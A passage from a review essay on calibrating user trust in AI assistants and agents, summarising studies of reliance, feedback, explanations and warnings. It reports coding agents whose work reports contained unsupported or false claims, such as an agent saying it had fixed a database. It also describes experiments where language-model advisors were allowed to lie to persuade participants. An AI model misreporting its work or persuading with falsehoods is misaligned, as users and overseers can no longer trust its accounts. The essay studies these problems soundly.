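2. To catch bad work, people need to see what the system did and be able to check it. To keep mistakes small, they need limits on what it may do and ways to undo it.
3. Developers can provide all of this without estimating anyone's trust.

So effort should go first into making work checkable, bounded and reversible.

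The first premise appears in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a paper on explaining AI systems' limits to lay users. It argues that successful interventions depend on users recognising when a system is reliable and when it isn't, rather than on shifting their average trust. Baltes and colleagues summarise a supporting point from philosophy, that a person's trust can match a system's ability by luck, without good evidence. An adaptive assistant might bring a user's trust to the right level without giving them that evidence, whereas work that the user can check supplies it.

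Programmers say they want such safeguards. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked what would make them give the agents more autonomy. Of 175 usable answers, 66% mentioned reliability, and 59% mentioned seeing what the agent does and why, limiting what it can do, or being able to undo its mistakes. One developer would allow an agent broad freedom if it could not easily cause "a large, silent failure". Wu and colleagues suggest letting low-risk actions run automatically, requiring approval for risky ones and forbidding some altogether. They also suggest previews of what an action will change, and checkpoints from which developers can restore earlier work.

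Developers said they wanted these safeguards, but the survey doesn't show that providing them would improve decisions. Wu and colleagues leave open whether previews would lead to better approvals or just to more confidence. The survey also asked developers what would make them hand over more work, so the safeguards may themselves raise trust. If people then watch less closely, over-reliance becomes a problem again.

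Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and doesn't require approving every action. It recommends giving users a trustworthy view of what an agent is doing and simple ways to redirect it, and advises against rules that would force people to approve each step. Anthropic has unusually good data, but it also has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells a coding agent that such rules would slow down.

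A single level of trust may also be too coarse for agents. In *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents*, Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compare two uses of the same small code change. If a developer reads the change before accepting it, the main concern is whether it is correct and fits the surrounding code. If the agent adds it without review, the severity of a failure matters more, because a subtle error may go unnoticed until the software is in use. Their framework is conceptual and they have not tested it, but the example shows why the right safeguard can depend on how the agent is used rather than on how much the user trusts it.

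The case for checking is strongest when the agent's own account is unreliable. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports that agents had written about their work and found that 37% contained at least one claim that the agent's records contradicted or did not support. In another case they describe, an agent reported that it had repaired a database, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. An estimate of the user's trust would not have exposed the false claim.

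Mistakes are easier to catch and undo in software than in many other fields. Anthropic points out that people can run code to see if it works, while checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. There is also no simple way to reverse a mistaken belief. The safeguards view is therefore most convincing for agents that edit files and least convincing for chatbots that answer questions about subjects like planning law.

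### What the three views agree on

No one holding these views treats more trust as a goal in itself, but they all accept that trust influences reliance. Anthropic, for instance, thinks growing trust partly explains why experienced users let its agent act without approval more often. No one disputes that timely feedback helps, either. Jones and colleagues found that people who learned the right answers came to rely more on an accurate assistant than on an inaccurate one.

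Srinivasan and Thomason concede much of the conditions view. They accept that prompt feedback is rare in real settings and that their own attempts to infer trust from past interactions were not accurate enough, but they treat these as problems for better engineering to solve. Occasional outcomes might give the system some information, and users might still adjust their trust by comparing its answers with their own judgement. So the disagreement is largely about how much useful information remains in ordinary use.

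The conditions view and the safeguards view are easy to confuse because both cast doubt on trust estimates, but their supporters would change their minds for different reasons. Suppose an assistant could tell its users a week later which of its answers had been wrong. Supporters of the conditions view would then consider adapting to trust worth trying again. Those who hold the safeguards view would see telling the users as the useful step, and would still want evidence that adaptation added anything.

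The robot trials did not compare trust-adaptive behavior with a good fixed rule. For AI agents, such rules include previews, limits and checkpoints. A developer could combine these with adaptation, perhaps by having the agent ask for approval more often when a user seems too trusting, but estimating trust would be worthwhile only if it worked better than the fixed rules alone.

### Five questions that divide them

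The table shows what each view predicts. Where a view's supporters haven't addressed a question, the prediction is an inference from the premises above.

| Question | Transfer view | Conditions view | Safeguards view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does trust follow accuracy when users never learn the right answer? | Partly, and adaptation can correct the rest | No | Not dependably, so users need ways to check |
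| Do trust-triggered explanations, warnings and pauses help users of language models? | Yes, and more than showing them every time | Mainly on tasks with known answers and feedback | Only if they help users spot errors, and a fixed rule may do as well |
| Can an assistant tell how much its user trusts it? | Well enough, with better methods or by asking | Not from acceptance alone | Perhaps not, but it doesn't need to |
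| Do people supervise AI agents as they supervise robots? | Broadly, stepping in less as trust grows | No, because errors surface late and approval has many causes | No, they move from approving steps to watching and interrupting |
| Do the system and its user want the same thing? | Closely enough, if developers disclose the adaptation and avoid manipulation | Nobody can assume so | Not always, so protection shouldn't depend on it |

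Interventions might still help people whose trust is badly placed, so a finding that trust does not depend on accuracy would not settle the matter. A trial of the interventions themselves could separate the views better. It would compare an adaptive assistant with one that follows a good fixed rule, on open-ended tasks, with and without feedback. If the adaptive assistant did better even without feedback, that would support the transfer view most. An advantage only with feedback would support the conditions view, and no advantage would support the safeguards view.

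Whether trust can be estimated well matters most to the transfer view, which fails if the estimate is too poor to guide the intervention. In Chen and colleagues' table-clearing study, a person taking over from the robot was evidence of low trust. But Anthropic reports that experienced users of its coding agent interrupt it more often than new users do, while also approving more of its actions automatically. A system that treated every interruption of an agent as a sign of distrust could misjudge its most experienced users.

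The last question is whether the system and its user share a goal. The robot studies could assume so because the robot and its partner were playing for the same score, but a company's interests may differ from its users'. Srinivasan and Thomason note that a company selling a medical aid might worry more about over-reliance than under-reliance, because over-reliance could leave it liable. Baltes and colleagues describe the opposite pressure, noting that some of the studies that equated trust with acceptance had co-authors at companies that gain when more people adopt these tools. An assistant designed around that measure could count every accepted answer as a success, including the wrong ones. Benk and Sokol add that an AI system may change what its user wants, and so change the standard by which the user judges its advice.

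## Whether trust follows accuracy when users never learn the right answer

The robot trust models update trust after each success or failure, so they need an outcome for every action. Users can easily see the outcome in Chen and colleagues' tabletop task, but a chatbot's wrong answer often looks like a right one. If users miss the mistake, they experience it as a success, and under the models' update rule their trust should rise.

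### How unnoticed errors inflate apparent accuracy

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. If its user notices one error in five, they catch six of the 30 wrong answers and take the other 24 as correct. To that user, the assistant appears to be right 94% of the time.

If an assistant's accuracy is *a* and the user notices a share *n* of its errors, its apparent accuracy is 1 − *n*(1 − *a*). If the user notices one in five errors, an assistant that is right half the time appears right 90% of the time, and one that is right 90% of the time appears right 98% of the time. The 40-point gap between them looks like 8 points. The user therefore overestimates both assistants and has trouble telling which is more accurate.

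Users also doubt some right answers. If they doubt a share *f* of them, apparent accuracy becomes *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *n*). A 10-point gain in real accuracy then raises apparent accuracy by only 10 × (*n* − *f*) points. A user who doubts right and wrong answers at the same rate learns nothing about the assistant's accuracy, however many answers they read.

All this assumes that people at least lose some trust in the assistant when they notice an error. Jones and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether they do.

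### Five conversations with an advisor

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments and registered their hypotheses before analysing the data. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were hard, and in the first two experiments people got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. After each conversation they answered the question again.

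The advisor built a track record over the first four conversations by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

Experiment 1 had 123 psychology undergraduates, who saw the correct answer after every conversation. Experiment 2 had 128, who never saw it. In both, the last question was one on which the participant had been close to guessing. Experiment 3 had 420 undergraduates, randomly assigned to get feedback or not. Its last question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the advisor had to persuade them to abandon a right answer. About half of these students had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint stating the advisor's answer. Experiment 4 recruited US adults online. All 263 decision-makers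 got feedback, and some of them talked to another participant instead of a language model.

The last three columns of the table show how many participants ended the final round with the advisor's answer, depending on the advisor's record in earlier rounds.

| Experiment | Advisor | Feedback | Initial confidence in last answer | Always right | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
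| 1 | Language model | Yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Language model | No | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Language model | Yes | 95% | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | Language model | No | 95% | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3 | One-line hint | Yes | 95% | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3 | One-line hint | No | 95% | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4 | Language model | Yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | Another person | Yes | 90% | 51% | 45% | – |

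With feedback, people more often followed an advisor that had always been right than one that had never been right (p = 0.005 in Experiment 1 and p < 0.001 in Experiment 3). Without feedback, the advisor's record made no reliable difference in Experiment 2 (p = 0.86) or in the conversations in Experiment 3 (p = 0.35). Experiment 3 gives the strongest evidence that feedback was responsible, because it included both conditions and the effect of the advisor's record clearly differed between them (p < 0.001).

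Even with feedback, people did not fully adjust their trust. In Experiment 1, 61% followed an advisor they had seen proved wrong all four times, when about 40% would have switched by chance.

The 67% of participants in Experiment 3 who followed the advisor on the last question gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. Without feedback, only 38% of people with the same advisor did so, though the registered tests did not compare these two figures directly. Feedback had brought people's reliance into line with the advisor's record, but that record was a poor guide to the one answer they had to judge.

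Reliance also started high. In Experiment 4, when participants disagreed with the language model in the first conversation, it persuaded them 83% of the time. Although the model was always right, this rate had risen only to 90% by the last conversation. The change was not significant, though one exploratory comparison did find a rise. When participants in Experiment 1 disagreed with the advisor that was never right, it persuaded them 56% of the time in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. Chen and colleagues' model of trust allows for this pattern, because in it a success adds little when trust is already high.

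### Hints, human advisors and arguing for the truth

In Experiment 3, the language model persuaded 42% of people in conversation and 17% with a hint (p < 0.001). But on the main measure, the advisor's record mattered about as much for hints as for conversations. Jones and colleagues take this as a sign that people may simply have learned how reliable a cue was, much as they might with a gauge, and that the model's arguments added persuasion on top. The robot models represent how people learn about reliability but not the effect of arguments, which robots like the table-clearing arm can't make.

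Human advisors gained little from a good record. In Experiment 4, a perfect record raised the language model's success from 55% to 90%, but raised the human advisors' success only from 45% to 51%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The human advisors often didn't understand the answer they had to defend. Even when it was correct, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the language model. Their explanations may be why a perfect record helped them so little.

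Users might not need feedback if false claims were harder to defend than true ones. Jones and colleagues found that true claims had only a limited advantage. In the first two experiments, the model was about as persuasive on the last question with false answers as with true ones. Across 677 disagreements from all four experiments, chosen so that the advisor's record could not explain the result, it persuaded participants 81% of the time with true answers and 71% with false ones (p = 0.011).

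This advantage depended on how sure people were at the start. The estimated gap was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident and 17 points for people who were 90% confident. Participants had that kind of confidence in the first and last conversations of Experiment 4. On the last question, human advisors succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones. The language model had a smaller gap, 78% against 63%, which was just short of significance. With one-line hints, true answers had no advantage, so something about the discussion seems to expose weak positions.

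Users' confidence in their own answers is also an unreliable defence against persuasion. Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong. People who rated themselves as more expert were no better at resisting persuasion.

In the early conversations of Experiment 3, among people who got no feedback and disagreed with the advisor, 81% accepted its answer when it was true and 48% when it was false. Although people rejected about half of the false claims, by the last conversation those with the never-right advisor relied on it no less than those with the always-right advisor relied on theirs. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. Even the earlier arithmetic, in which every error the user notices lowers the assistant's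 apparent accuracy, is too optimistic if people need someone to confirm their suspicions first.

Participants' opinions of the advisor were slightly more sensitive to its accuracy than their behaviour was. In Experiment 2, they judged that the always-right advisor was wrong less often than the other two (3.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale), although they followed all three equally. In Experiment 3, such ratings reflected the advisor's record only when participants got feedback.

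Unlike ordinary assistants, these advisors were trying to persuade, had permission to lie, and made false statements in 94% of the conversations in which they defended a wrong answer. An assistant that makes an honest mistake may hedge, contradict itself or back down when the user objects. The participants also earned nothing for being right, had only five short conversations, and in the experiments without feedback were all students at one university. But real assistants differ in accuracy much less than an advisor that is always right differs from one that is never right, so people who missed the larger difference would probably miss the smaller one too.

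### How people can judge an advisor without feedback

Jones and colleagues had expected people to notice some signs of a bad advisor without feedback, because earlier research on advice suggested that they could. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) found that advisors' reputations form quickly and are easier to lose than to gain. Participants estimated the dates of historical events and received advice as a year with a range around it. A range of 900 years shows that an advisor is guessing, as does dating the US constitution to 1450. A good estimate may also help participants remember the date themselves. An advisor who picks one of two options reveals much less, and one who can argue may explain away an answer that looks wrong.

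In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2018), 46 volunteers judged which of two boxes, on screen for 160 milliseconds, contained more dots. They then heard one of four advisors' opinions and could revise their answer. The advisors had photographs and recorded voices, but a computer generated their opinions. Two advisors were right 80% of the time and two 60%. Participants gave more weight to the more accurate advisors, and hearing a tone after their own wrong answers made no reliable difference to this. Among the 23 people who got no such feedback, an advisor's accuracy affected how far they changed their answers (p = 0.01), though its effect on their trust ratings was less certain (p = 0.07).

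They could do this because agreement is evidence of an advisor's accuracy. Suppose a person is right with probability *p*, an advisor is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent. On a two-option question they agree with probability *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*). The dot task adjusted its difficulty so that people were right about 71% of the time. At that accuracy, a person would agree with the better advisor on about 63% of trials and with the worse one on about 54%. People can judge advisors more accurately by giving a disagreement more weight when they feel sure of their own answer, and Pescetelli and Yeung found signs that they do this.

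This is the earlier formula for apparent accuracy in another form. A person who blames every disagreement on the advisor catches its errors when the person is right (*n* = *p*) and doubts its correct answers when the person is wrong (*f* = 1 − *p*). If the person is right only half the time, they agree with any advisor on half the questions, however accurate it is. Jones and colleagues set up their first four conversations this way. Each participant had initially answered two of the four questions correctly and two incorrectly, all with high confidence, and the advisor agreed with them on two, so participants could not judge its accuracy from how often it agreed with them.

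Learning from agreement also takes many repetitions. *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) reports nine experiments in which 360 people got to know two computer-generated advisors and then chose which to consult. Without feedback, they chose the more accurate advisor 57% of the time in the dot task, a small but reliable preference (p = 0.003). They showed no such preference when the questions were about the dates of historical events.

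Given the agreement formula, this difference is unsurprising. In the dot task, people spent 60 trials with each advisor, and the better one would agree with them about five more times than the worse one. In the history task, people were right only 59% of the time and had 15 questions with each advisor, so the better advisor would agree with them only about 0.5 more times, on average, which is too few to notice. But it would also give about three more right answers. People who saw the correct dates could count those, and they chose the better advisor 67% of the time.

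Without feedback, people preferred advisors who tended to agree with them, by 61% to 39% in the dot task and 63% to 37% in the history task. They had no overall preference between an accurate advisor and an agreeable one, but with feedback they chose the accurate one 83% of the time. Without feedback, an assistant that agrees with its users' existing opinions could therefore seem more accurate than it is.

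In all these studies, people committed to an answer before they received any advice. Chatbot users often have no answer of their own to compare with the reply. The older findings are more likely to hold for people who often ask an assistant to check work they have already done in a field they know well.

### How well users tell right answers from wrong ones

A user who knows nothing else about an answer can still use the explanation to judge it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much this helps. They showed 122 people questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Some questions were multiple-choice on academic subjects, and others were trivia.

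The researchers then calculated how often a person gave a higher rating to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. Participants did so 59% to 60% of the time, depending on the model. The models' internal probabilities, which participants did not see, were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time.

The user in the earlier example, who notices one error in five and never doubts a right answer, would score 60% on this measure if ties count as half. The one-in-five figure was invented, but it corresponds to about the same ability as these participants had.

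In a second set of experiments, with 179 people, longer explanations raised participants' confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject did no better than others. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such questions than the models tested, but the remaining mistakes are presumably harder to spot.

Steyvers and colleagues also found a partial remedy. When the wording of the explanation matched the model's internal confidence, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure", people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own final answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They could see that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to find a better one. This would still help chatbot users if it prompted them to look the answer up, which the experiment did not allow.

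### What happens when users do learn of errors

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) shows how confident errors affect trust when users find out about every one. The study dates from before most people had much experience with chatbots. Participants played a betting game with a simulated question-answering system. In each of 60 rounds, they saw an answer and the system's confidence in it, bet up to 10 cents on whether it was right, and then learned the truth. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know the answers beforehand.

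The system was normally right 70% of the time, and its confidence was a useful guide to whether it was right. For some players, it gave five wrong answers with high confidence in rounds 11 to 15, then went back to normal. These players then bet about 5 cents a round, compared with 7 cents among players who had seen no such errors. They also became worse at judging when the system was right (78% compared with 89%).

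Trust was slow to recover. In a follow-up that varied the number of errors, players who saw five errors still bet 5.3 cents in the last 20 rounds, compared with 6.8 cents for players who saw none. They earned less as a result, even though the system had long since returned to its earlier accuracy. A single confident error had no clear effect, and nine errors lowered bets no more than five did. Correct answers given with low confidence also reduced bets, but by less.

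This broadly fits the robot models, but in the table-clearing model a failure has the same effect however sure the robot seemed, whereas Dhuliawala and colleagues' players reacted to the mismatch between confidence and outcome. A trust model for a language-model assistant would probably need to account for how confident the answer sounded. If nobody had revealed the answers, the players might have taken the five confident errors for successes.

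A survey of everyday users found more mixed results. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) asked 192 people, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland and Austria, about hallucinations, which are false but plausible statements by a language model. About two-thirds of the chatbot users had come across one, 18% said they hadn't, and 14% weren't sure. One wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected."

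When respondents were asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a slight fall and 31% a large one. Those who reported no change may include people who never trusted the chatbot much, people who expected occasional mistakes, and people who considered the mistakes they saw unimportant. The survey can't separate these groups because it didn't measure the accuracy of the answers people received or their trust before and after an error.

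Some respondents lost trust while taking the survey, which included an example of a hallucination. A few had not known that hallucinations occurred. One of them had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts and now wondered whether to stop using it, although the quality of those summaries had not changed. Learning that a tool makes errors can evidently lower trust, but it doesn't show users which of the answers they received were wrong.

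### Which part of the robot trust model survives

When users soon learn whether an answer was right, the central idea of the robot model holds up well. People rely less on a language model after they see it fail, and they keep relying on one they see succeed. The robot model would need different numbers, because reliance on language models starts higher than the robot studies suggest and rises little from there. It would also need terms for how confident the assistant sounds and how persuasively it argues.

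Without feedback, the rule for updating trust has no reliable input. The assistant can't tell which of its answers were wrong, let alone which errors the user noticed. If a developer had it count every unchallenged answer as a success, its trust estimate would keep rising, whereas reliance in Jones and colleagues' second experiment stayed roughly where it started. The advisor's past accuracy, which the robot model uses to estimate trust, didn't reliably predict what people would do next. People's confidence in their own answer predicted it much better.

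The robot model's other rule, which turns trust into behaviour, has had no equally good test in which users get no feedback. Jones and colleagues asked participants for their opinions of the advisor only at the end, so they could not check whether changes in trust came before changes in reliance.

The evidence here supports the conditions view over the transfer view, at least when questions are hard and users have little experience with the system. The older advice studies are the exception, and they apply to users who already know a good deal.

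### Tasks that supply feedback

When code has tests, users can see most failures soon after they happen, as they can with a spreadsheet formula, so the robot findings have a reasonable chance of carrying over to such code.

The value of tests depends on how many faults they catch. If a coding assistant gets 70% of its tasks right and the tests catch four in five of its faulty solutions, it will appear right 76% of the time, which is much closer to the true rate than 94%. If the same assistant writes both the code and the tests, it may misread the request in the same way twice, and the code will then pass the tests while doing the wrong thing. An agent's own statement that the tests passed is weaker evidence still, given how often Yang and colleagues found unsupported claims in such reports.

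A developer who repeatedly sees an assistant's code pass tests may also come to trust its advice on software licences. The tests give the developer feedback on the code but not on the advice.

When a task provides no feedback, users can sometimes get it by checking answers themselves. In Ryser and colleagues' survey, 38% said they always checked what the chatbot told them and 51% said they did so selectively. Several said they checked answers that seemed wrong or strange. This is a sensible way to catch errors, but it misses the convincing ones, so it is a poor way to learn how accurate the assistant is.

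Checking a few answers at random would work better for that purpose. If the assistant gets 70 of 100 answers right, a user who checks 20 at random will find about six errors in those 20 and estimate its accuracy at about 70%. The user who notices one in five of the assistant's errors will also find six, but will estimate its accuracy at 94% because they count every answer they never checked as correct.

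## Whether trust-triggered explanations, warnings and pauses help users of language models

Few users are likely to check answers at random, so developers might build caution into the assistant and adjust that caution to the user's trust. Srinivasan and Thomason tested this idea most directly, in four experiments with a simulated decision aid and one with a real language model.

### Adapting a decision aid to trust ratings

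Each participant answered 30 questions. For each question, they chose an answer, saw the aid's recommendation with a confidence score, made a final choice and learned the correct answer. They also rated their trust in the aid out of 10, and this rating determined how the aid presented its next recommendation.

In the science task, people with at least an undergraduate degree chose between two answers to school questions, such as which property of water makes it a good solvent for salts. In the medical task, doctors chose one of four diagnoses for an invented patient, and were right 74% of the time on their own. Each condition had 30 people in the science task and 20 in the medical task. One version of the aid was right 71% of the time and gave confidence scores that matched its accuracy. Another version, used only in the science task, was right 64% of the time and was overconfident.

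In a preliminary study without interventions, Srinivasan and Thomason grouped decisions by trust rating. Over-reliance rose with trust (correlations of 0.50 to 0.78) and under-reliance fell (−0.74 to −0.90). People over-relied most at ratings of 9 and 10 and under-relied most below 5, so the researchers made the aid intervene at those levels.

When trust was below 5, the aid added three or four sentences supporting its recommendation, and users had to wait 15 seconds before deciding. Under-reliance at these moments was 13% to 31% lower than without the intervention, and final decisions were 10% to 19% more accurate. Most of these improvements were statistically significant. The largest came with the overconfident aid, which also produced the most moments of low trust.

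A language model wrote these explanations under instructions to argue convincingly for whichever answer it was given, even one it judged to be wrong. Accepting more advice would not have helped much by itself. People working alone got 67% of the science questions right, and the simulated aid's errors were random, so the better aid would be right in about 55% of disagreements and the overconfident one in about 47%. If the gains are real, the explanations must have helped people judge which advice to accept, perhaps because the arguments for wrong answers were weaker.

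When trust was above 8, the aid kept its recommendation but gave one or two reasons why it might be wrong. On the water question, for example, it recommended "strong polarity" but added that low pH might also make some salts more soluble. These counter-explanations reduced over-reliance at high trust by 10% to 23% and raised accuracy by 8% to 20%.

Showing the same explanations with every recommendation worked less well. Constant supporting explanations lowered the doctors' accuracy. In the science task with the better aid, they increased under-reliance among people whose trust was low. Constant counter-explanations helped less than adaptive ones, and with the overconfident aid they left highly trusting users worse off than no intervention did. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who see an explanation every time see many misleading ones and stop trusting all of them.

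With the better aid, people who received supporting explanations when their trust was low and counter-explanations when it was high made more accurate decisions overall than people who received only one of the two. This was true for both the science questions and the diagnoses.

The researchers also tested delays that gave people no new information. When trust was high, a forced 10-second wait after the recommendation reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. When trust was low, showing the message "The AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds before the recommendation did not help. The AI did no extra reasoning during that time, and people could not use the wait to compare two answers because they had not yet seen the recommendation. Part of the benefit of the supporting explanations may also have come from their 15-second delay.

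### The test with a real language model

The last experiment replaced the simulated aid with Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from 2024. Sixty people answered the science questions, half with an adaptive version of the assistant and half without. For each question, the model generated ten answers with reasoning. The most common answer became the recommendation, and its share of the ten became the confidence score. When a user's trust was low, the adaptive assistant showed one line of reasoning that led to its recommendation. When trust was high, it showed one that led to the other answer, if any of the ten did.

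| Measure | User's trust | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | Below 5 or above 8 | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Under-reliance | Below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Over-reliance | Above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% |

All these figures come from questions where the user's first answer differed from the model's. The pattern matches the results of the earlier experiments, though Srinivasan and Thomason report no significance tests for it.

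It is unclear what caused the drop in over-reliance. Highly trusting users could see a counter-explanation only when the model's ten answers were not all the same, and a model is more likely to be wrong when its answers differ. The assistant was therefore adapting to its own uncertainty as well as to the user's trust, and either could have reduced over-reliance. No group saw explanations with every answer, so the experiment also can't show that a trust-adaptive language model works better than one that always explains its answers.

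### Whether timing caused the gains

The main results compare moments of extremely high or low trust in one group with such moments in another. Participants were randomly assigned to groups, but not to high or low trust, and earlier interventions may have changed whose trust was high or low later in the session.

An invented example shows how this could mislead. Suppose that half the high-trust moments in the group without interventions come from credulous users, who accept 80% of wrong advice, and half from careful users, who accept 30%. Over-reliance at high trust is then 55%. In the group with interventions, counter-explanations lower some credulous users' trust ratings to 8 or below, which removes half of the credulous users' high-trust moments. Careful users account for two-thirds of the high-trust moments that remain, so over-reliance at high trust is about 47%. That is 8 points lower,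 although nobody has become better at spotting wrong advice at a given level of trust.

There is no sign that this happened, and the bias could also be in the opposite direction. If explanations raise the trust of the doubters who are easiest to persuade, the people whose trust stays low will be those who are harder to persuade, and the intervention will look less effective than it is.

Comparing all the disagreements in each group, regardless of the user's trust, largely avoids the problem because everyone stays in their randomly assigned group. Adaptation still helped on this measure in almost every case, but by less. Some reduction is inevitable because the aid intervened on only some of the questions. Srinivasan and Thomason did not test these overall differences for significance because the aid behaved identically in both groups when trust was not extreme. That is an odd reason, since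 this is the comparison that random assignment protects best.

The samples at extreme levels of trust were also small. When the researchers calculated results for each person, including only people with at least three relevant questions, most conditions had fewer than ten people for measuring under-reliance or over-reliance. Most had fewer than five for the two combined. The trends were similar to the main results, but with so few people they could easily be due to chance.

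Even a sound comparison with no intervention would not show that the trust rating picked the right moments. To show that, the researchers would have needed a group that received the same number of explanations at random times. The group that saw explanations constantly got them more often as well as at different times, so any benefit of the trust-triggered ones may come from people paying more attention to an explanation that doesn't appear every time.

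Experiments can include controls for the timing of help. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) compared well-timed help from a language model with mistimed help and help at random moments. Participants rated the well-timed system as more efficient, dependable and benevolent than either alternative. These ratings suggest that people notice good timing, but they don't show that it leads to better decisions.

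Finally, the gains may depend on the trust ratings and the revealed answers. Asking for ratings seems to have had little effect on accuracy, since people who gave none were about as accurate (60.2% against 61.9%). Revealing the answers matters more, because without them reliance stops following accuracy, as Jones and colleagues found, and ratings of 5 and 8 might no longer indicate when people go wrong. Without ratings, the assistant would also have to infer trust, which the researchers tried but could not do well enough.

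So far, the evidence fits the conditions view's prediction that these interventions help mainly on tasks with known answers and feedback. The transfer view may still be right about ordinary conversation, but that needs to be tested in a trial.

### A chatbot that compared trust with trustworthiness

A user's trust rating of 9 out of 10 is a problem only if the system doesn't deserve it. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot meant to take this into account by comparing the user's trust with the system's trustworthiness, each scored from 0 to 1.

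The trust score was based on whether the participant accepted each answer, which counted for about 85% of the score, and on four ratings, including how reliable the answer seemed and how critical the task was. The trustworthiness score started at 0.925, the underlying model's result on a general-knowledge benchmark, and then changed with each good or bad event in the conversation.

The chatbot classed the user as over-trusting if trust exceeded trustworthiness by more than 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial tasks or 0.08 for hiring. It then displayed the warning "Please verify the output carefully. The system can make mistakes." If trust fell below trustworthiness by the same margin, the chatbot told the user that it generally performed well.

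A hidden human operator planted faults by altering participants' requests before they reached the model, judged how serious each fault was, and decided when the model should correct or explain something. Fifteen people each worked on legal, financial or hiring tasks, for a total of 144 recorded steps.

One session shows how the loop was supposed to work. A planted fault lowered the chatbot's trustworthiness score from 0.925 to 0.730. The participant, who had no legal background, then trusted the chatbot more, and their trust score rose to 0.876. A second fault cut trustworthiness to 0.492, which was 0.384 below the participant's trust score. After the participant saw the faulty answer, their trust score fell to 0.650.

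Such reactions were the exception, as the trust score did not change after 16 of the 25 planted faults. This was equally true of people with and without relevant expertise. The warning also seemed to make little difference. The chatbot detected over-trust and showed only the warning on 26 steps, and the trust score stayed the same on 21 of them.

Corrections narrowed the gap on all six over-trusting steps where the operator used them, but mainly by raising the chatbot's score for its own trustworthiness. The score rose automatically because a correction counted as evidence of trustworthiness. Participants' trust also rose on three of the six steps.

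Ding and colleagues say that their study cannot show what caused any change in trust. The operator chose when to intervene, often soon after a participant's trust had fallen, and every participant used the version with warnings. Trust might have risen on those 21 steps even without a warning. The trust score was also crude, because a participant who privately doubted an answer but accepted it anyway would barely affect the score.

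The study is more useful as an example of how such a system can go wrong. Every participant began as "under-trusting" only because their initial trust, which averaged 0.66, was below the benchmark score. The gap was wide enough to trigger a response on 103 of the 144 steps. People have little reason to heed a message that appears most of the time, especially if it doesn't point to anything in the answer.

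Okamura and Yamada's written warning changed drone operators' behaviour, but the operators could act on it by examining a photograph of the road. A chatbot user who reads "verify the output carefully" has to work out which sentence to verify and how.

More specific messages can lower trust. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports an experiment with an interface that exposes manipulative tactics in a language model's messages. The 238 people who used it rated the model's good intentions at 3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0 among the 250 people who did not. They also intended to rely on the model less (3.2 compared with 4.2) and found its advice less accurate and helpful. Such an interface could therefore lead people to discard good advice along with bad.

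Lower trust doesn't always change what people do. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface for asking questions about research papers, which shows each claim beside the evidence for it. The 26 participants trusted the language model less when they used this interface, but their reliance did not change significantly. They may have trusted the interface more because it exposed the model's weaknesses, and this may have offset their lower trust in the model.

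### Expressions of doubt, explanations and sources

An assistant that intervenes at the right moment must also say something useful. Several experiments have tested likely kinds of message, but none varied the message with the user's trust.

The wording of an answer can greatly affect how much people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's", and 88% when it began "I'm sure it's". *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) found in an experiment with 404 people that expressions of uncertainty reduced over-reliance on answers to medical questions and made people's own answers more accurate. First-person expressions of doubt worked better than impersonal phrases such as "there is uncertainty".

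More detailed information about uncertainty does not necessarily help users more. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) showed 192 people a language model's answers to eight difficult medical questions. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw either a single score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or red highlighting on words that the model had been less likely to choose.

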